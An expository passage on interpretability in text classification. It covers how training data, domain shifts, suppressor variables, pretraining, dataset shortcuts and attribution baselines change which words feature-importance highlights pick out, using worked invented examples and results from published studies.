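One simple way to set a weight is to count the reviews in which the word occurs. If the training set has as many positive as negative reviews, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative reviews that contain the word, the smoothed log-odds weight is

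$$w = \log \frac{n_+ + 1}{n_- + 1}$$

with the natural logarithm. Adding one to each count keeps the weight finite for a word that never occurs with one of the labels. The following counts are invented.

| Word | Training reviews | Positive | Negative | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delicious | Grocery | 300 | 10 | 3.31 |
| good | Grocery | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.69 |
| delicious | Instruments | 1 | 1 | 0 |
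| good | Instruments | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.69 |

In a text with both "delicious" and "good", the grocery classifier gives the most importance to "delicious" and the instrument classifier to "good". Chrysostomou and Aletras found the same contrast between their pantry and music models. In the invented example, though, "good" has the same weight in both classifiers, and it ranks first in the instrument classifier only because the weight of "delicious" is lower there. A highlight depends on the order of the scores, so a word can become highlighted even if what the model learned about it hasn't changed.

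The zero weight for "delicious" is based on two instrument reviews. If both had been positive, the weight would be $\log 3 = 1.10$, and "delicious" would be the top word for the instrument classifier too. This would happen in a quarter of samples even if the word had no relation to the label among instrument reviews. Two training sets from the same domain can therefore produce different highlights for texts with rare words. The seed experiments of Zafar, Donini and colleagues don't measure this variation between samples, because every run uses the same training examples.

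A word's weight also depends on the size of the training set. With a tenth as many grocery reviews in the same proportions, "delicious" would occur in 30 positive reviews and one negative one, and its weight would fall from 3.31 to 2.74. The weight of "good" would stay at 0.69. Smoothing pulls the weights of rare words towards zero, and so do the penalties on large weights that many training procedures use. Yelp has almost 70 times as many examples as the Treebank, so a comparison between models trained on the two partly reflects the difference in sample size.

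Unequal numbers of positive and negative reviews have little effect on the weights in a properly fitted classifier, because it compares the rates at which a word occurs in each class. Suppose a training set has 9,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, and a word occurs in 90 of the positive and 10 of the negative ones. The raw counts would give the word a weight of 2.11, but it occurs in one percent of each class and so carries no information about the label. The classifier therefore gives it a weight close to zero and accounts for the surplus of positive reviews in the constant $b$. The imbalance still makes the weights of negative words less reliable, because they rest on few examples.

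A word's weight is also different from the strength of the evidence that it is related to the label. Sheoran, Kanojia and colleagues (2020), in *Recommendation Chart of Domains for Cross-Domain Sentiment Analysis*, select the significant words of a domain with the statistic

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_+ - \mu)^2 + (n_- - \mu)^2}{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is half the number of reviews with the word. For the invented grocery counts, this gives 333 for "good" and 271 for "delicious", which is the reverse of the order by weight. "Good" has the higher value because it is so common, although a single occurrence of "delicious" changes the prediction more. A list of a domain's most significant words is therefore an unreliable guide to what a model trained on that domain will highlight.

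### Words whose sentiment depends on the domain

"Delicious" loses its weight among instrument reviews because it rarely occurs there. Other words are common in two domains but relate differently to the label in each. Sheoran and colleagues point out that "unpredictable" is praise for a book's plot but a complaint about a car's steering. *Learning Domain-Sensitive and Sentiment-Aware Word Embeddings* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of "lightweight", which is usually positive for an electronic device, because the device is easier to carry, and negative for a film without much depth. A word can also matter in one domain and be almost neutral in another. For example, "comfortable" matters in clothing reviews but is almost neutral in film reviews. Words such as "good" and "interesting" usually keep their sentiment across domains.

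A word's weight can reverse without changing the highlight. Suppose "lightweight" has a weight of 1.5 in an electronics classifier and −1.5 in a film classifier, "good" has a weight of 0.69 in both, and $b$ is zero. For the text "lightweight but good", the electronics classifier gives a score of 2.19 and predicts "positive", while the film classifier gives a score of −0.81 and predicts "negative". "Lightweight" is the top word for both, so token agreement for a one-word highlight would be perfect, even though the word counts toward opposite labels.

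If the text also contained "great", with a weight of 1.5, both classifiers would predict "positive". "Lightweight" would then count against the film classifier's prediction. A study that ranks words by their signed contribution would drop it from the highlight, while one that ranks them by absolute size would keep it. Whether a change in the training data changes the highlight can therefore depend on how the study treats negative scores.

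Sheoran and colleagues measure such reversals by comparing how strongly a word goes with positive and negative reviews in each domain. If $P_1$ and $N_1$ are its shares of positive and negative reviews in one domain, and $P_2$ and $N_2$ those in the other, the distance is

$$|P_1 - P_2| + |N_1 - N_2|$$

If positive reviews contain 90 percent of a word's occurrences in one domain and 20 percent in the other, the word has a distance of 1.4, out of a maximum of 2. The measure averages this distance over the words that clearly favour one label in both domains, and adjusts for how many such words the domains share.

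They also trained a neural network on each of 20 kinds of Amazon review, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and tested it on all the others. The model trained on book reviews labelled 69.8 percent of automotive reviews correctly, against 83.2 percent for the model trained on automotive reviews. The automotive model labelled 71.3 percent of book reviews correctly, against 81.6 percent for the book model. These losses come from missing words, reversed words and every other difference between the domains combined. Both transferred models still scored far above the 50 percent expected from guessing, so much of what they learned about individual words must carry over.

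Blitzer, McDonald and Pereira used such shared words well before BERT, in *Domain Adaptation with Structural Correspondence Learning*. Their method starts from "pivots", words such as "excellent" that are frequent in both domains and behave similarly in them. For each pivot, it trains a linear classifier on unlabelled text to predict from the other words whether the pivot is present. If "delicious" in grocery reviews and "crisp" in instrument reviews both help to predict "excellent", the two words get similar values on a small set of new features. A sentiment classifier trained on instrument reviews with these features will then give some weight to "delicious", even if none of its labelled examples contains the word.

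*Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders* (Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira, 2007) extended the method to sentiment in product reviews. The extended version reduced the error due to the change of domain by an average of 30 percent compared with the original and 46 percent compared with a supervised baseline. The improvement suggests that unlabelled text contains usable information about the sentiment of unfamiliar words. It also means that a word's importance need not depend only on the labelled examples.

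### Weights that depend on other words

The log-odds formula sets each word's weight separately. Most classifiers, including logistic regression and neural networks, fit all their weights together, so a word's weight also depends on which other words occur with it.

Suppose reviewers in one domain use "good" both as praise and in the phrase "a good while", as in "it took a good while to arrive". The phrase is equally common in positive and negative reviews, and "while" occurs only in this phrase. The counts below are for 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews.

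| Words in the review | Positive | Negative | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" and "while" | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| "good" without "while" | 320 | 160 | 0.69 |
| neither | 480 | 640 | −0.29 |

A linear classifier reproduces all three log-odds with $b = -0.29$, a weight of 0.98 for "good" and a weight of −0.69 for "while". The word "while" occurs in 200 reviews of each class, so it has no relation to the label on its own. Its weight is negative because it identifies the reviews in which "good" is not praise, where the classifier has to offset the contribution of "good".

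In a second domain, "good" occurs in 400 of every 1,000 positive reviews and 200 of every 1,000 negative ones. The word "while" again occurs in 200 of every 1,000 reviews of each class, but its occurrences are unrelated to those of "good". A classifier fitted to these reviews gives "good" the same weight of 0.98 but gives "while" a weight of 0. The weight of "while" therefore differs between the two domains even though its counts are the same.

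This can change a highlight. Suppose both classifiers are given the review "Took a good while and broke", and "broke" has a weight of −1 in both while the remaining words have none. Both predict "negative". In the first, "broke" contributes 1 towards that label and "while" contributes 0.69, so a two-word highlight consists of "broke" and "while". In the second, "while" contributes nothing. A reader who compared the two explanations might wrongly conclude that "while" is a sign of a bad review in the first domain.

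Statisticians call a feature like "while" a suppressor variable. It has no association with the label by itself, but it improves predictions because it is related to a feature that does. The general pattern is clearest with two continuous features $x_1$ and $x_2$ that follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution within each class. If the two classes have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and the difference between their means is $\delta$, the optimal linear weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. Now let the classes differ only in the first feature, so that $\delta = (1, 0)$, and let both features have variance 1 and correlation $r$ within each class. The weights are then

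$$w \propto \frac{1}{1 - r^2}\,(1, -r)$$

With $r = 0$ the weights are $(1, 0)$, and the classifier ignores the second feature. With $r = 0.8$ they are $(2.78, -2.22)$. The second feature now has a large weight, although it still has the same distribution in both classes. The classifier uses it to subtract part of the random variation in the first feature, which makes the classes easier to separate. If the classes are equally common, the best possible accuracy rises from 69 to 80 percent.

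*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe et al., 2013) describes this problem in studies of brain recordings, where a researcher might take a large weight on a measurement channel as a sign that the channel contains the signal of interest. In one simulation, the first channel had a correlation of 0.83 with the class label and the second had a correlation of 0.04. The best linear classifier achieved a correlation of 0.92 by combining the two channels, giving the second twice the weight of the first.

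The same problem affects the methods that produce highlights. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores that common methods assign in a version of the two-feature example with adjustable variances. Gradients give the suppressor its non-zero weight. A popular test of explanations, which removes a feature and measures the loss of accuracy, also gives the suppressor a non-zero score. The pattern approach, an alternative that uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output, gives it a score of exactly zero.

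In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) say that LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients also assign importance to suppressors. They regard this as a basic failure. They argue that a feature should receive importance only if it is statistically associated with the label, because people use explanations to check models against expert knowledge or to look for real relationships in the data. For example, a doctor who sees age highlighted may wrongly conclude that it is related to the disease, when the model only uses it to adjust a blood pressure reading that varies with age.

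It is reasonable to give "while" importance in an account of how the first classifier processed the review above, but not in an account of what the word implies about reviews. Deleting "while" changes that classifier's score by 0.69. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues question whether such a model really "uses" the suppressor, with the example $x_1 = y - x_2$. The best model adds the two features and recovers the label $y$ exactly, so its output is statistically independent of $x_2$. If $x_2$ changed in the real world, $x_1$ would change with it and the sum would stay the same. But an attribution method changes one input and leaves the rest of the text as it is, so the output changes.

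They also argue that nobody can interpret a model's weights without knowing the correlations in its training data. This is harder to dispute, and it matters directly for comparisons between domains. If a word is highlighted for one model but not for another, the two training sets may differ in how the word relates to the label, or only in how it relates to other words. Word counts by label can't distinguish these cases. It is unclear how often the second case occurs in reviews. Most pairs of words are only weakly correlated, so large suppressor weights are probably most common in fixed phrases and among words that modify one another.

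### What pretraining changes

The counting example treats "delicious" as a symbol with no connection to any other word, so a classifier with no labelled examples of it can't give it a weight. A pretrained network already has an embedding for the word, which reflects the contexts where it appeared in the pretraining text. Words with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings.

A simplified model shows how word statistics affect the weights. Each word's weight is $v \cdot e_i$, the dot product of a learned vector $v$ and the word's embedding $e_i$. Suppose the embeddings have two coordinates, one for approval and one for food, with "great" at $(1, 0)$ and "delicious" at $(0.8, 0.6)$. Training on instrument reviews produces $v = (2, 0)$, and training on grocery reviews, where food words are often praise, produces $v = (2, 1.5)$.

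| Training reviews | Weight of "great" | Weight of "delicious" |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Grocery | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The instrument classifier gives "delicious" a substantial weight, even though none of its labelled examples contain the word, because "delicious" shares a coordinate with "great". The top word still changes from "delicious" to "great", but the two classifiers differ much less than in the counting example.

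If no instrument review contains a word with a food coordinate, training never changes the second number in the instrument classifier's vector $v$, which is treated as zero in this example. That number stays at its random starting value, which is usually small, so the effect here would be slight. In principle, though, the random seed has the most influence on words that differ from everything in the training data, and these are common in texts from another domain.

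Words with similar embeddings can have opposite sentiment. Shi and colleagues note that "good" and "bad" occur in much the same grammatical contexts, so embeddings based only on context can place them close together. An unfamiliar word may then be near both positive and negative words. Their method learns from sentiment labels as well as contexts. It gives each word one embedding shared by two domains and a separate one for each domain, and estimates how likely the word is to have the same meaning and sentiment in both. "Lightweight" can thus have different representations for electronics and for films.

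Ziser and Reichart (2016), in *Neural Structural Correspondence Learning for Domain Adaptation*, combined pretrained embeddings with the older idea of pivots. Their three-layer network compresses a review's non-pivot words into a short vector and predicts the pivots from that vector. The embeddings help the network represent reviews similarly when they use different but related words. BERT has no explicit pivots, but its pretraining task is a broader version of this one, in which the network predicts many kinds of missing words from the words around them.

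In BERT, the vector for a token also depends on the rest of the sentence. A linear classifier adds 0.69 for "good" wherever the word occurs, even in "doesn't look good". *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg* (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) discusses such phrases as a long-standing difficulty for sentiment analysis, because negations, modal verbs and intensifiers can reverse a word's sentiment or change its strength. BERT can represent "good" differently in "doesn't look good" and "sound good". A token's importance therefore depends on the text it appears in, and the model has no general weight for "good".

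Training data can therefore change a highlight in ways that word counts don't capture. Two domains may use "good" equally often and with the same share of positive reviews, but differ in how often it follows a negation. A network trained on the domain where it does so more often would have more opportunity to learn how negation affects the word, but it may not learn this. In 2020, Poria and colleagues considered it unclear whether models such as BERT learn how words combine to express sentiment or learn only surface patterns.

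### Tests on pretrained models

Experiments on fine-tuned networks support the simplest part of the linear account. When a single name determined the label in Loncour and colleagues' artificial sentences, that name received nearly all the importance, regardless of the seed. The evidence from natural reviews is only indirect, because Chrysostomou and Aletras do not report word counts by label, which are needed to check whether a token's importance follows its log-odds.

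*GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) tests the opposite case, a word with no relation to the label. The researchers wrote female, male and non-binary versions of 1,610 sentences about the plots of well-known books. For example, "She touches the heart of her aunt" became "He touches the heart of his uncle". BERT had to identify the version. Words that are not gender-specific occur equally often with each label, so the log-odds formula would give them a weight of zero. The researchers then measured what share of the total importance went to the gender-specific words.

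Researchers trained several versions of BERT on the same sentences, varying only which parts of the network they trained. Four of these models labelled between 98.7 and 99.8 percent of the test sentences correctly, yet their explanations differed. Gender-specific words received a larger share of the importance when the researchers trained the embeddings and the final classification layer than when they trained only the classification layer or trained the attention layers as well. In one sentence, input times gradient gave high importance to "she" in a model with retrained embeddings, and to the name "Bella" in the model with fine-tuned embeddings and attention layers.

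Word counts can't explain these differences, because the training sentences were the same throughout. Wilming, Schulze and colleagues attribute part of the importance given to other words to gender stereotypes that BERT acquired in pretraining. As evidence, they cite a small network with one attention layer that they trained only on the new sentences. Its explanations were better by their measure, but it is also much simpler than BERT, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. The attribution methods may also contribute, since they gave different results for the same model.

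Suppressors are another possible reason, especially in a harder version of the task in which only the words that refer to the subject of the sentence change. In "He visits his aunt and her dog", for example, "her" refers to the aunt and stays the same in every version. A model could use "aunt" to discount "her", much as the linear classifier used "while" to discount "good". *GECOBench* would count any importance on "aunt" as an error, although the word would have helped the model find the right label.

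The experiment doesn't test this explanation separately. A direct test would fine-tune BERT on two sets of reviews that have the same count of every word under each label. Certain words would occur together in one set and independently in the other. If the highlights differed more between the two sets than between seeds, the relations between words would have to be the cause.

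## Cues that predict the label in one dataset only

A classifier gives weight to any word that predicts the label in its training data, whatever the reason. A director's name that occurs mostly in positive film reviews can get as large a weight as "delicious" did in the invented grocery reviews. But the name would predict the label only while reviewers liked that director's films. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut or a spurious correlation, because it predicts the label in one dataset but not in the task generally.

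Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, point out that standard statistical learning doesn't separate the two words, since both carry information about the label. They propose a causal criterion instead, under which a cue is spurious if changing it would not change the correct label. Replacing "delicious" with "tasteless" makes a positive review negative, but naming a different director doesn't change the review's label.

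### How datasets acquire shortcuts

Some shortcuts come from how researchers collect texts. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1 and 3 percent of tweets are abusive, so a random sample would contain too few abusive tweets to train on. Researchers therefore search for topics that attract abuse, and the vocabulary of those topics then predicts abuse within the dataset.

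Labelling can also create shortcuts. In the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, pairs of sentences are labelled according to whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote sentences to fit the labels, and their habits left clues in the wording. Kaushik and colleagues trained a network on the second sentences alone, even though the correct label depends on both. It labelled 69 percent of the test examples correctly, while always choosing the most common label would score about 35 percent. They then tested it on pairs in which editors had rewritten the first sentence so that a different label applied. The second sentences were unchanged, so the network gave the same answers as before and its accuracy fell to 15 percent.

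A classifier learns shortcuts because training favors any cue that reduces errors on the training examples. A held-out test set rarely exposes them because it is usually a random part of the same collection. Suppose a cue matches the label in 90 percent of a collection but in only 50 percent of texts from elsewhere. A classifier that uses this cue alone will score 90 percent on the held-out texts and 50 percent on the others. A classifier that has learned the task but makes a mistake one time in ten would get the same score on the held-out texts.

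### Sports words in an abuse dataset

Waseem and Hovy's dataset was the one most often used for detecting abusive language when Wiegand and colleagues examined it. It contains 16,165 tweets, 35.3 percent of them abusive. Waseem and Hovy collected the tweets with 17 query words, and many of the results discuss whether women are suited to be football commentators. Wiegand and colleagues ranked words by how strongly they are associated with abusive tweets. "Commentator" came first, and "football", "announcer" and "sport" were also in the top ten. In a Twitter dataset closer to a random sample, the top ten consisted of insults, slurs and swear words.

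Researchers trained FastText, a fairly simple text classifier, on the Waseem and Hovy tweets and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labelled 70 percent of them abusive, but when the researchers read the tweets, they found that at most 5 percent were.

The usual evaluation, ten-fold cross-validation, did not show how large the problem was. With each tenth of the data serving once as the test set, the classifier had a macro F1 of 80.5, compared with only 71.8 and 70.4 for two other datasets collected by topic. The high score was odd, because more than half of the abusive tweets contained no word from a lexicon of abusive words and should have been hard to recognise. Removing 25 topic words lowered the score to 74.7, and removing the query words lowered it to 76.3. Even without these words, a classifier could partly recognise abuse by an author's style, because two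 accounts had written more than 70 percent of the sexist tweets and a single account had written 99 percent of the racist ones.

On five other abuse datasets, the same classifier scored between 53.0 and 61.7. This drop is harder to interpret than the result for the 500 tweets, which test particular words, because the datasets also differ in platform and in what their annotators counted as abuse. A highlight on "football" in a harmless tweet would look wrong to a reader but could well be faithful to this classifier.

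### Film reviews with reversed labels

Kaushik and colleagues changed the training distribution without changing the domain. They took about 2,500 IMDB reviews, half of them positive, and asked crowd workers to edit each one so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. In one review, the editor changed "worst" to "wildest" and a rating of 3 stars to 8.

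The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier and of BERT on original and revised test reviews.

| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both sets (3,400) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

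In the linear classifiers trained on only original or only revised reviews, some of the largest weights belonged to words with little apparent connection to quality. In the original reviews, "romantic" went with positive labels and "horror" with negative ones. After training on both sets, these words no longer predicted the label. Editors left "romantic" in place, so a positive original and its negative revision both contain it. Its positive and negative counts are therefore equal in the combined data, and its log-odds weight is zero.

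In a linear classifier, the weights also determine which words the explanation highlights. A model trained on the original reviews could therefore highlight "horror" in a negative review, while a model trained on both sets would highlight something else, even though all the training texts are film reviews with much the same vocabulary.

The linear classifier depends less on shortcuts than its drop from 80.0 to 51.0 suggests. Some editors reversed a review by adding sarcasm or by changing "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic", and a classifier that only adds up word weights will still count "fantastic" as praise. Kaushik and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the original reviews without the passages that the editors had changed, which gives a better measure of this dependence. These classifiers scored 57.8 percent on complete reviews, so the unedited words carried a little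 information about the label. BERT scored 49.2 percent in the same test, no better than guessing. Its smaller losses in the table also suggest that it depends less on such cues, which the researchers think may be a benefit of pretraining on a larger body of text.

Models trained on both original and revised reviews usually did better in other domains than models trained on the same number of reviews, all original. BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews rose from 85.3 to 89.4 percent. This would be expected if the editing had removed cues that hold only for film reviews. But the edited text has regularities of its own, since BERT could tell original reviews from revised ones 77.3 percent of the time.

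### Hate speech classifiers on other corpora

Bose, Aletras and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection*, fine-tuned BERT on one of three hate speech corpora (HatEval, Dynamic and the Waseem and Hovy tweets) and tested it on another. Macro F1 for the six possible transfers ranged from 46.7 to 67.5 and averaged 57.3. They attribute some of the errors to shortcuts, such as when a classifier labelled "Genocide is never ok" and "Women are goddesses" as hate.

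Models trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets transferred worst. They scored 52.6 on HatEval, where models trained on Dynamic scored 63.3, and 46.7 on Dynamic, where models trained on HatEval scored 53.2. This fits the earlier finding of biased sampling, but the Waseem and Hovy training set also has the smallest share of hateful examples, which could also explain the poor transfer.

To find out which words cause such errors, Bose and colleagues added a procedure that runs after each pass over the training data. It needs about 1,000 labelled examples from the second corpus, and for texts wrongly labelled as hate it works as follows:

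1. It averages each token's attribution score over the training texts that the model labels as hate, and keeps the highest-ranked tokens.
2. It finds the tokens with the highest scores in the wrongly labelled texts from the second corpus.
3. It drops any token that also scores highly in texts from that corpus that the model correctly labels as hate.
4. It flags the tokens that remain and are also on the list from the first step.

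A mirrored version handles hateful texts that the model missed. The next training pass penalises the flagged tokens' attribution scores by adding the sum of their squares, times a constant, to the usual loss.

The average F1 rose from 57.3 to 58.7 with scaled attention, 58.9 with integrated gradients and 58.4 with DeepLift. For comparison, Bose and colleagues also penalised words whose frequency differed significantly between the two corpora, which gave an average F1 of 58.0. They suggest that frequency differences are a weaker guide because the model may not use those words.

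The gains are small, so the flagged tokens may account for only a small part of the transfer problem. The penalty may also have left the model free to use related words. Another difficulty is that annotators of different datasets may disagree about what counts as hate, which is why Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021) left hate speech out of a similar study, *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*. When they disagree, a model can score poorly on a second corpus even if it learned the first corpus's definition perfectly.

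### Comparing important words across datasets

A shortcut that holds in only one dataset should be important there and unimportant elsewhere. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) used this idea to search for shortcuts without needing a list of suspicious words.

Their method first collects the words that matter to a fine-tuned BERT model. For every text in dataset A, it takes the attention weights behind the vector that the classification layer reads and multiplies them by the probability of the predicted label. It averages the results for each token $t$ over the dataset and converts them into a share $I_t$ of the total. Rare tokens can get high shares by accident, so it applies a penalty that depends on the number of occurrences $c_t$:

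$$\hat{I}_t = \log I_t - \frac{\lambda}{\log(1 + c_t)}$$

The same model then processes dataset B. After rescaling both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1, the method ranks tokens by the difference

$$D_t = \tilde{I}_t^A - \tilde{I}_t^B$$

and flags those with the largest values as possible shortcuts in A.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that "delicious" can still rank high on this list, because it is useful in restaurant reviews and rare in film reviews. They therefore add a test that replaces each flagged word with synonyms and measures how much the model's accuracy changes. The method removes a word from the list if the change is small, which suggests a genuine domain term, and treats a large change as evidence of a shortcut. For example, replacing "bread" with "loaf" in a kitchen product review changed the prediction from negative to positive.

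To check the lists, they showed three crowd workers each word with sample sentences and asked whether the word determined the sentiment. The table gives the share of the top 50 words that the workers judged to be shortcuts.

| Texts | Important words | After the comparison | After the synonym test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treebank film reviews | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

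The comparison helped little for film reviews, where most of the improvement came from the synonym test. For kitchen reviews, the initial list was already mostly brand names and terms such as "utensils". Replacing attention with integrated gradients gave similar shares for film reviews and Yelp. The strength of the rarity penalty mattered more. Two of the settings tested, $\lambda = 4$ and $\lambda = 10$, shared only 56 percent of their top 50 words.

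The penalty also makes the comparison depend on how often a word occurs. With $\lambda = 6$ and natural logarithms, a word that occurs once loses 8.7 points and a word that occurs 1,000 times loses 0.9. A word can therefore seem unimportant in dataset B just because it is rare there.

The human check also doesn't establish that a word is associated with a label in the training data. A worker who marks "utensils" has said only that the word doesn't determine the sentiment. For example, the Yelp list includes "burgers", "patio" and "pancakes", but the model behind it had been fine-tuned only on film reviews, so it could not have learned shortcuts from Yelp's labels. The list shows which words received high attention scores in unfamiliar text, and those scores may have come from pretraining.

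### Domain terms and shared shortcuts

Even with perfect importance scores, the comparison would show only whether a word matters in both datasets, not whether it is legitimate evidence.

| | Important in both datasets | Important in one |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine evidence | "great" | "delicious" |
| Shortcut | "Jew" in two abuse datasets | "football" in one abuse dataset |

The comparison flags both words in the right-hand column. This causes more than a few errors, because many genuine words don't carry over to other domains. Katakkar and colleagues used film reviews in which annotators had marked the passages that showed the sentiment. Of the distinct words in those passages, 45.6 percent also occurred in a set of Amazon reviews, and only 47.6 percent of these shared words were more common with the same label in both datasets. For Yelp, the figures were 78.3 and 65.1 percent. These figures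 somewhat exaggerate the problem, because marked passages can contain neutral words such as "the", which would keep the same label only about half the time.

The effect on a list of flagged words is easy to calculate. Suppose 2 percent of a model's important words are shortcuts, as in the Treebank list. Suppose also that 90 percent of the shortcuts fail to carry over, but so do half of the genuine words. The share of shortcuts among the flagged words is then

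$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.5} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 percent. The 90 and 50 percent are invented, but they show how a reasonable-looking test can leave a list that consists almost entirely of genuine words.

Comparing two datasets does not reveal shortcuts that both share. Wiegand and colleagues report that almost 80 percent of the 256 mentions of "Jew" in one dataset are in abusive posts, and earlier studies had found that names for groups of people tend to co-occur with abuse. Two datasets collected by searching for abuse may both have this bias. The word would then be important in both, and a reader comparing them would mistake it for a genuine cue. For the same reason, a comparison between two sets of film reviews might not reveal that "horror" is a shortcut.

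The synonym test helps with some of these cases, but it can also give the wrong result. "Delicious" could fail if the model handles a rarer synonym badly, and a shortcut could pass if the model treats similar words the same way. The test doesn't work for a director's name, which has no true synonym. A more direct test is the causal criterion, which is whether changing the word would change the correct label. But someone has to judge what the correct label is, because the importance scores don't contain that information.

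*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) looks for shortcuts without a second dataset. It compares each token's nearest neighbours among the model's vectors before and after fine-tuning, because training on a shortcut is expected to move the token towards genuine sentiment or toxicity words. This might distinguish the director's name from "delicious", which should already be close to other words of praise before fine-tuning. But a word like "unpredictable", whose sentiment depends on the domain, might also move without being a shortcut.

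### Low agreement as a good sign

In the search for shortcuts, a word that matters in only one domain is suspicious. Chrysostomou and Aletras interpret differences between domains in almost the opposite way, inferring that a low correlation between models indicates less reliance on spurious correlations. They base this on the finding that a second classifier did best with highlights from scaled attention and DeepLift, the methods with the lowest correlation.

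Their comparison cannot show this about the models, because all five attribution methods explained the same trained classifiers and differed only in how they scored tokens. Any shortcuts those classifiers had learned were therefore the same for every method.

The conclusion also conflicts with the expected effect of domain-specific shortcuts, since models that relied on them less would agree more. Suppose a film model highlights "Spielberg" in "Spielberg made a great film", while a restaurant model highlights "great". If retraining removed the film model's dependence on the name, the model would probably highlight "great" too, and agreement on this one-word highlight would rise from 0 to 1. Agreement could fall only if the two models shared a shortcut and then replaced it with different domain terms.

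There are other possible explanations for these results. A method with a low correlation may be more sensitive to differences between models, whether those come from a shortcut, a domain term or the random seed. Two models can also highlight different words that are each enough to determine the label, so a second classifier can use either highlight. Chrysostomou and Aletras suggest in their appendix that the methods with high agreement may generalise better across domains but be limited by how poorly their highlights work even in-domain.

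The pattern has exceptions. When a second classifier learned from highlighted Yelp text and was tested on Treebank sentences, scaled attention gave the worst F1 of the five methods (59.3), even though it had the lowest token agreement for that pair of models. Integrated gradients had the highest agreement and came close to the best result (69.3 against 69.8 for plain attention). The advantage of scaled attention also depends on whether the highlights are separate tokens or unbroken phrases. On Yelp reviews, it beat input times gradient by 23.5 points with separate tokens and by 10.0 points with phrases.

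Some of the published scores look unreliable. For unbroken phrases, all 18 integrated gradients scores are identical to another method's score in the same row, including the standard deviation, which suggests a copying error. So are five of its nine Amazon scores for separate tokens. These scores matter to the argument because integrated gradients is one of only two methods with consistently high correlations.

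A fair test would keep the attribution method the same and vary how much the models depend on shortcuts. Researchers could train one set of film and restaurant models on original reviews and another on the same total number of reviews, some original and some label-reversed, using several seeds for each. They could then compare the models' explanations of the same texts. Agreement between the two domains should be higher for the models trained with reversed reviews if domain-specific shortcuts cause much of the disagreement, and lower if Chrysostomou and Aletras are right.

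## What the highlighting method adds

Highlights depend on the attribution method as well as the model, so a comparison of training data has to use the same method throughout. An attribution score compares the model's output on a text with its output on a baseline, such as a blank input, a shortened text or an average over other texts. Changing this baseline can change the highlight even if the model stays the same.

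### Background averages

For a linear classifier, a word's SHAP score equals its weight if the reference is an empty text. In practice, SHAP usually compares the text with a sample of background texts instead. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the score for this case:

$$a_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the background average of $x_i$, which for a word is the share of background texts that contain it. The formula holds when words occur independently. In that case, adding word $i$ changes its expected contribution to the score from $w_i\mu_i$ to $w_i x_i$, whichever words came before it, so the average over all orders equals that difference.

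Suppose a classifier gives "delicious" a weight of 2 and "good" a weight of 1.5. If the background texts are instrument reviews and 2 percent of them contain "delicious", the word scores 2 × 0.98 = 1.96. If they are grocery reviews and 60 percent contain it, it scores 2 × 0.40 = 0.80. "Good" occurs in 30 percent of the texts in both backgrounds, so it scores 1.5 × 0.70 = 1.05 in each. Switching the background from instrument reviews to grocery reviews therefore changes the top word from "delicious" to "good".

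Words absent from a text also receive scores, but a highlight doesn't show them. A word with a weight of 2 scores −0.04 in a text that lacks it if 2 percent of the background texts contain it, and −1.20 if 60 percent do.

When a model trained on instrument reviews labels grocery reviews, either domain could reasonably supply the background texts. If a study used each model's own training texts as the background, two models with identical weights could produce different highlights for the same sentence. Using the same background for all the models avoids this.

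Chrysostomou and Aletras used an all-zero embedding as the reference for integrated gradients and DeepLift, so background averages can't explain their agreement figures. But a blank input isn't neutral either, because different models can give different outputs for it. Suppose two models both give "positive" a probability of 0.95 on a review, but one gives it 0.90 on the blank input and the other 0.40. The integrated gradients scores add up to 0.05 for the first model and 0.55 for the second. A model trained almost entirely on positive reviews could well resemble the first one. Its word ranking would then be based on how a very small change in output is divided among the words.

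### Two versions of SHAP

Words do not occur independently, and there are two ways to define the output when only some of them are known. The interventional version fixes the known words and fills in the rest from the background, ignoring any relation between the two. The observational version fills in the rest from texts that are likely given the known words:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big], \qquad v_{\text{obs}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

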